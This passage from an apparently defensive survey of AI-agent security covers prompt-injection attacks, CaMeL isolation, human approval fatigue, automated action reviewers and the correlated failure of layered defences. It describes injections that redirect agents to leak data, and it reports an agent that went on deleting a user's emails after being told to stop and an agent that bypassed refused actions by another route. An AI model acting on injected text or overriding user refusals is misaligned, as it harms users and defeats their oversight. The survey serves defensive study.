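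The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated the database text as data, but put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the entire request as instructions from its user and added the email to its plan.

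Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with separate channels. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest having a reader agent summarise untrusted mail for the main agent. This setup could have the same problem, because the summary can carry an injected instruction if the main agent receives it as ordinary text.

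### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of function in its original AgentDojo evaluation as comparatively modest. Most later tests found a larger loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on banking tasks, *SecureClaw* (2026) used all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated cases. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues also found a large drop, from 80% to 30.0%.

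| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 75% with their own system, enforcement on |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 75% with their own system, enforcement on |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 27.5% | 90% with a filter, PromptArmor |
| Zhang and colleagues, five models | 13.3% | 95.3% with no defence |

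Some of these figures come from developers of competing systems, who had less reason to tune CaMeL than its designers did. The results also depend on how well the tools are documented. CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before the tool has run, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Both the original evaluators and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions.

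Better models reduce the planning problem. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL without policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may lose less. Screen-based work remains harder, and the approach tested by Foerster and colleagues retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance. A better planner also cannot complete a task if the policies forbid a data flow it requires. In the banking tests, turning the policies on cut completion by almost half.

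CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in these tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded in *SecureClaw*, and 1.3% succeeded in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where CaMeL completed fewer than one in seven ordinary tasks. Some of the apparent security probably came from unfinished work, since an agent that stops before issuing a refund cannot issue the wrong one.

Garby and colleagues recovered much of the lost function by letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before reading any of it, such as using a bill's contents to make a payment. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the advance approvals, the system blocked this attack but could not do the legitimate task either. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases because the user has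 chosen to rely on the file.

### Isolation as the foundation

The main argument for isolation is that its limits do not depend on the model's judgement. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. A few dozen attempts were often enough to get past the filters described earlier. If the tax folder is outside the sandbox, the 800th attempt to open it fails for the same reason as the first. The limit still works when attackers get better models, and it also protects the user from the agent's own mistakes. Isolation can also reduce interruptions for users, as *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports for routine tasks, with no loss of success.

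It is hard to set limits for an agent whose job keeps changing. *Sapien* (2026) addresses this by having a language model write a new policy for each request, using only the user's words and the tool documentation, so a hostile email cannot influence the policy.

This protects the policy from the email, but not from the model's own errors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that nothing guarantees that a model-written policy grants only the privileges a task needs. The policy is the model's prediction of those privileges, so it may be wrong even if the software enforces it perfectly.

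Some limits also cannot be known at the start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of inviting a user named in Bob's message and adding her to the channels he lists. Before reading the message, the system cannot know which user or channels to allow. It can either grant broad permissions at the start or update the policy after reading the message and so let outside text influence it. The paper concludes that a language model or other learned model must make at least some of these security decisions. If so, isolation in open-ended work must rely partly on a model's judgement.

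Isolation therefore works better for limits that an owner can set without knowing the next request, such as keeping the tax folder out of the sandbox, putting keys in a vault and denying a mail-reading agent permission to send. These measures cause little disruption if the agent's work never needs what they remove. CaMeL's approach suits repetitive jobs such as entering invoices, where someone can write the policies once and reuse them. If the owner asks the agent to answer whoever needs a reply, no fixed list of recipients will be complete, and the owner may have to decide about each unfamiliar address.

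## Human oversight: approval and permission by people

People can oversee an agent by approving individual actions, as when the agent asks its owner about an unfamiliar address. They can also write rules before it starts, review its work afterwards, or stop it and reverse what it has done. Each role requires different things from the person and the system.

| Role | In the invoice example | What it depends on |
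|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The owner sees a request to email a file and allows or refuses it | Attention at that moment, and a prompt that makes the consequences clear |
| Writing rules in advance | The owner decides that the agent may never send anything from the tax folder | Time to think, and a rule that still fits later cases |
| Reviewing afterwards | The owner reads a list of messages sent and files changed | A complete and readable record, and actions that the owner can still undo |
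| Stopping or reversing | The owner halts the agent partway and restores a file | Noticing in time, a stop control that works, and a backup |

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works best when the owner can undo them. The owner can restore an earlier version of an expenses spreadsheet after a bad edit, but cannot take back an emailed tax folder once a stranger has read it.

Some products give users several oversight roles. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user for a simple approval or hand the action back so the user can change its details.

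*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences.

### How carefully people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan probably gets more scrutiny because it describes the whole job in terms the user understands.

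In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. But the stakes were low throughout each session, so they don't explain the decline. It fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after seeing many similar ones.

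People judge their own attention more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which seems a sensible way to ration attention.

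Many users stop approving actions altogether. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody looked at the action. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision. Because these are reports of failures, they can't show how often a person's refusal prevented harm. They do suggest that better prompts alone would leave much of the problem unsolved, since the user had switched the prompts off in most of the 105 cases.

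A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent even more freedom.

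### What a prompt lets a person judge

Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval prompt shows. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

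Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 20 volunteers to each interface, and each of the 80 volunteers judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the combined consequence in one sentence and linked it to the events behind it.

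| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Stating the consequence was associated with a further drop of about 8 percentage points in unsafe approvals, but after statistical adjustment the 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers saw either the log or the consequence statement and approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

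The small fall in legitimate approvals matters more when unsafe requests are rarer than in the experiment, where they made up half the total. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people approved at the same rates, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would cause about 19 extra refusals of legitimate requests for every extra refusal of an unsafe one. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably approve more of everything, which would reduce both kinds of extra refusal.

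### Rules written in advance

A standing rule should spare the owner this repeated effort. The owner can consider it once, when no task is waiting, and the runtime can then apply it to every later action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules give better protection.

The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan compared three designs:

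- **Case-by-case approval** (34 people). The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). A language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- **User-written policy** (35 people). Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

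The policies gave the weakest protection. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of overreach with case-by-case approval, 53.9% with automated review and about 40% with policies. After adjustment, policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between policies and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

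Yan recruited more people for the policy group after random assignment ended, which could have distorted the comparison. However, among the 94 people recruited before then, the policy and case-by-case approval groups differed by 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the gap.

The policies achieved little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the policy group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Policies cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing the rules.

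When participants in the policy group saw a prompt for an overreach action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% under case-by-case approval. This gap doesn't establish that writing rules made people more permissive afterwards, because the two groups did not see the same prompts. Everyone in the case-by-case group judged all seven overreach actions. In the policy group, people who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see the requests to read bank transactions or private messages, which they would probably have refused. Removing the most cautious people from the count raises the approval rate even if nobody's judgement has changed. Yan could adjust for which actions appeared, but not for who saw them. The main result avoids the problem because it counts all seven actions for every participant, including actions that a rule allowed or blocked automatically.

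Overreach in this experiment also wasn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88.2% of the case-by-case group approved, and many of them may have welcomed the help. But participants in the policy group approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach actions that they had said beforehand an assistant should never take.

Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for this category. "Never" was riskier in the other categories, and across the group "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Yan suggests narrower rules, for example by recipient or amount, which people might be more willing to commit to.

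Experienced users write firm rules, but often to allow actions rather than block them. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to cover almost any program.

Another approach is to predict the user's decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various situations. A model that learned from these answers predicted others with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only when confident, which left at least a quarter of cases undecided. This approach works only if the answers reflect real preferences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, so an assistant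 that learned from everyday clicks might learn to approve most requests.

### How isolation and automatic review reduce prompts

Isolation reduces the number of actions people have to approve. An agent without a sandbox may need permission for nearly every command, while a sandboxed agent asks only when it needs something outside the permitted folders. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures come from different products and probably different kinds of work, so new users can't assume they will get either reduction.

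The remaining prompts are also more informative, since each concerns an attempt to cross a boundary. But the owner no longer sees what the agent does inside it. If the boundary includes the mailbox and permission to send, as in the leak described earlier, the agent can forward the user's mail without a prompt.

Developers now pass many of the remaining decisions to a second model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

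- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of them.
- The reviewer denied the other seven. In four of these cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, consistent with the rough figure of 200-fold that Trębacz and colleagues give for Codex sessions overall.

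Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Hostile text in a document therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reviews it. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

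In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and an earlier version of its classifier did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a general request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite a shared record of changes.

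Flagging an unsafe action for a person to review does not always stop it. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged every overreach action, but participants then approved 46.1% of them. Claude Code's classifier instead blocks the action and leaves the agent to find another way, so a tired user has fewer chances to let it through. When Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind their interface to block actions directly, the number of attacked runs in which unsafe actions went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 ordinary tasks.

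Automatic review shares the weaknesses of other model-based defences. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it never examines actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A budget for attention

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much attention each arrangement demands. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Suppose one developer would receive 200 prompts a day without a sandbox. Yan's case-by-case group spent about 8 seconds per decision, while the volunteers who saw a combined consequence took a median of 33 seconds.

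| Arrangement | Prompts per day | Time at 8 seconds each | Time at 33 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 200 | 27 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Sandbox, with Cursor's 40% reduction | 120 | 16 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Sandbox, with Anthropic's 84% reduction | 32 | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| The same sandbox, with automatic review | About one every eight days | Seconds | About half a minute |

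Few people will spend almost two hours a day reading prompts. With the larger sandboxing effect, however, reading every prompt properly takes less time than glancing at all of them would without sandboxing. The larger effect also keeps the number of prompts below 50 a day, the point after which Anthropic's testers caught very little.

Only a small share of prompts deserve attention under any arrangement. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%. At that rate, the developer with 32 prompts a day would see one request worth refusing roughly every three days, after about 55 minutes of careful reading. Without the sandbox, the same request would be one of 625, and reaching it would take almost six hours of reading. A person can hardly stay alert for such a rare event, so cutting the number of harmless prompts is likely to improve safety more than urging users to concentrate.

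Automatic review saves even more time, but the person never sees the harmful requests that the reviewer wrongly approves. At the rate in its test, Anthropic's classifier would let through about 11 of every 100 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's testers would let through about 86. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even the volunteers with the best interface approved 24 of every 100 unsafe requests. Those requests were different and probably harder to judge, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives little support to the idea that having a person approve every action is safest for routine work.

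The saved time is most useful for the few decisions that a reviewing model can't settle, such as whether a supplier has really changed its bank account. An owner who gets one such question a week can take ten minutes to phone the supplier.

### Reviewing afterwards and stopping

If the user can undo an action, the agent doesn't need to ask first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system built on this idea. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user reviews the actual changes once, at the end, instead of guessing what each command will do. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

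Without such a system, recovery is uncertain. Among reported incidents with known outcomes, 40% involved some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Undoing changes can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

To stop an agent, a person must notice the problem in time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, although The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small.

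The stop control must also work when the model ignores instructions. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions were only text in the agent's context, which the model could disregard. A dependable stop control has to end the process or withdraw its credentials, and the agent must not be able to change the settings that govern it.

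Refusing a single action can leave a similar gap. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that Codex, after having several requests refused, stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Users often want the agent to look for an alternative, such as when it can finish the job without a password. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. In the invoice example, the owner could then forbid the agent from sending the tax documents by any means, instead of refusing only one email.

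## Independence: when two defences fail together

The usual argument for stacking defences is that their miss rates multiply. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that, if the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of success is the product of their miss rates.

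The argument holds only if the filters fail independently, so that the second misses just 10% of the attacks that the first missed. But those attacks got past the first filter because something about them was hard to detect, and that may also make them hard for the second filter to detect.

### The joint miss rate

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula that drops the assumption. Let θ₁(x) be the probability that the first defence misses a particular attack x, and let Q₁ be the average of θ₁ over all attacks, counting common attacks more heavily. Define θ₂ and Q₂ in the same way for the second defence. If chance errors on any one attack are unrelated, then:

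P(both miss) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance measures whether the two defences tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplication gives the right answer only when it is zero.

Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and 10% are hard, and each of two filters misses 2% of the ordinary ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10% of all attacks. Together they miss 0.9 × (2%)² + 0.1 × (82%)² = 6.8%, of which the covariance contributes 5.8 percentage points. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both filters 67% of the time.

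A second filter with the opposite weaknesses would do far better, even if it also missed 10% of attacks on average. It might miss 11.1% of ordinary attacks and none of the hard ones.

| Attacks missed | Ordinary (90% of attacks) | Hard (10% of attacks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first filter alone | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| By both, if they share weaknesses | 0.04% | 67% | 6.8% |
| By both, if their weaknesses are opposite | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

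Small chances add up over repeated attempts, so a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent tries. At the 6.8% rate, an attacker who sent ten attacks at random would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% if the filters were independent.

Resending the same message is not an independent try, because whatever stopped it once will probably stop it again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) accounts for this in a simulation based on how often a small open model obeyed injected instructions. In one set-up, the attacker's success rate after ten attempts fell to 93.6% when they resent the same prompt each time. That is still high, and an attacker who rewords each attempt does better.

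### Separately written programs

The theory comes from software reliability. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program without communicating, so that the system could use the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't guarantee that the programs fail independently. They defined θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is then the variance of θ plus the square of its mean. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

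When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with an invented case of four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in this example they do so 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often.

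Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so the extended model replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. Two methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A pair of individually weaker methods can even fail together less often than a pair of the best ones if their weaknesses differ enough.

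Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and the researchers ran each program on a million random test cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

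Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities also failed together, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain the shared failures.

Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper limits its conclusion to the one application it tested and does not reject the use of several programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average does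 not guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

### Attackers who choose the hard cases

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability has a place in security, because a system's owner has to decide which defences to buy without knowing what attacks are coming, even if the attacker knows. Some security specialists disagree because attackers choose inputs to make a system fail, whereas a flight-control program doesn't face such inputs.

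Attackers control which attacks arrive, so a defence's average miss rate on last year's attacks may be a poor guide to its miss rate on next year's. Attackers who find a hole may also exploit it heavily until someone closes it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. An owner can then calculate the joint miss rate for each type and look for the highest, since a determined attacker will look for it too.

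Measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack also makes them easier to combine. If one of the defences performs equally well against every attack of a given type, the covariance within that type is zero and the defences' miss rates can be multiplied. For example, a sandbox that doesn't contain the tax folder stops every attempt to open it, but stops no attack that misuses the agent's permitted access to email. If a filter in front of the sandbox misses 10% of each type, the combined miss rate is zero for attacks on the tax folder and 10% for attacks that misuse email.

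The two defences with the best average scores may therefore not be the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini describe a better approach, "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

### A guard model that reads the same text

Many stacks use a second language model, a guard, to check the first. Suppose the invoice email says that the user's accountant has asked for the tax folder, and the agent prepares to send it. The guard reads the same email to decide whether the action is justified, so the claim that misled the agent may mislead the guard too. The attacker can also add a sentence addressed to the guard.

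*Parallax* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety instructions in an agent's prompt, which rely on the same kind of model that the attack exploits. A separate guard model also has trouble telling instructions from data whenever it reads text the attacker wrote.

The argument shows that the two models can fail together, but not how often they will. A guard has a narrower job than the agent and may have been trained for it. Its designers can also stop it from seeing the documents the agent has read, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's classifier. Some hostile text can still reach the guard inside a tool call, such as in the body of an outgoing message.

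### Measurements on agents

The most direct measurement so far comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested several defences separately on the same 1,119 possible agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One defence was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, taken from a system Yang had developed. The others were language models acting as judges. The table shows the results for the rules and three Claude models.

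| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
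| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

The last column shows how many independent layers, each with the geometric mean of the pair's miss rates, would produce the same joint miss rate. Rules and a judge were equivalent to about two independent layers, as expected if their miss rates can be multiplied. Two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 or 1.3.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.38 layers, while the rules and the DeepSeek judge were worth 1.84. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, whose earlier work Yang cites, tested seven jailbreak defences on one model and found that failures were correlated in all 15 pairs they could measure, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, correlations in that range raise the share that both miss from 1% to between 3.7% and 7.8%.

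A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rules, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

Yang took each of the four possible three-judge stacks and added either the rules or the remaining judge. The rules caught more of the actions that the stacks had missed, but the size of their lead depended on how Yang counted requests for human review. When a request counted as a catch, as in the table, the rules caught 31 missed actions across the four stacks and the fourth judge caught 21. When it counted as a miss, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. The first method assumes that a person will refuse the action, which is optimistic given how often people approved dangerous commands in the tests described earlier.

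These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. The rule pairs had only seven to ten joint misses each, and Yang's prespecified statistical test could not establish independence. On another research team's set of shell commands, where every defence missed most cases, the rule pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Also, nobody was trying to defeat the defences, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

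Independence also helps little when a layer misses most attacks. On actions involving cloud services and infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked, so even with independent errors they could catch only about half of what a judge let through.

Correlated layers can still be worth having. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a second defence reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything the first one lets through. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), each defence that relied on the model's behaviour allowed at least one leak with a severity of 0.9 or more. Stacking several of them limited the worst leak to a severity of 0.10 over 5,000 attacks, but some leaks still occurred. A filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks without help from the others. Like the leakage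 detection discussed earlier, such a filter only has to recognise a known secret.

### Common causes of failure

Layers with different mechanisms can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, so that 0.1% get past all three. Now suppose that in 1% of attacks, the attacker has a stolen administrator password that can switch off every layer. The total rises to about 1.1%, and adding more layers that the same password can switch off cannot bring it below 1%.

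| What the layers share | How they can fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's model in the agent, filter and reviewer | The same wording misleads all three, or one update weakens them all | Include a layer that doesn't use a language model |
| One administrator credential | A thief changes the sandbox settings, filter and approval rules | Use separate credentials for separate controls |
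| One host or runtime process | A malicious plugin interferes with the filter, the logs and the approval prompts | Enforce some limits outside that process or machine |
| One list of known threats | An attack absent from the list passes every scanner that uses it | Use scanners with different sources of evidence |
| One person | A tired owner approves both the skill and the action it requests | Enforce the most important limits automatically |

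Whether copies of a defence help depends on how the attacker defeats them. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a service with several servers, each server adds work if the attacker has to guess a different strong password for each, but if they all run software with the same back door, breaking into the rest takes almost no extra effort. Replacing one vendor's model with another's can likewise protect against a bad update or a stolen account at one company, though Yang's results suggest it does little about shared blind spots.

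Model updates can change a stack even when the owner changes nothing. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested several models with identical, blatant injections. Claude refused all 26 and the GPT-5.6 models refused all 30, but earlier GPT and Gemini configurations complied in 18 of 36 and 27 of 36 cases. An owner may not know which model is running. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, the service supplied Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the call records revealed the change.

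One successful attack step can also weaken the next defence. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 205 attack tests on six agents of the OpenClaw family. Attempts to gather information about accounts, services and valuable files succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, and the researchers report that these successes made later stages of an attack easier. If an agent reveals where its credentials are stored, the defence protecting them faces a better-informed attacker than the one it was tested against.

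### Legitimate work

Legitimate tasks, like attacks, have to get past every layer in their way. If five independent checks each wrongly block 5% of legitimate tasks, only 0.95⁵, or 77%, get through. The figure would be 95% if all five checks blocked the same tasks, and 75% if no two checks blocked the same task. It is therefore better for defences to overlap in their false alarms but not in the attacks they miss.

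Each extra check also stops fewer attacks than the one before, but blocks almost as many legitimate tasks. Suppose the same five checks each miss 10% of attacks, again independently. Out of every 100,000 attacks, the second check stops another 9,000, but the fifth stops only nine more. Out of every 100,000 legitimate tasks, the fifth check still blocks about 4,100 that would otherwise have gone ahead. Adding it might be justified if a single breach would be disastrous, but not for routine work.

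False-alarm rates can also change with the set-up. One of Yang's judges wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of tests and 76 in another. The judge was recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet both times, but Yang had changed how it received its instructions and cases between rounds. A stack that completes most tasks in a trial may therefore block many more of them after a seemingly minor change.

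### Layers on different attack paths

This arithmetic applies only to layers that the same attack has to pass. A skill scanner and an email filter usually protect different paths, so a malicious skill faces only the scanner and a malicious email only the filter. If each defence misses 10% of the attacks it checks, each kind of attack gets through 10% of the time, not 1%. An attacker who can try both has a 19% chance that at least one will work, if the two outcomes are independent.

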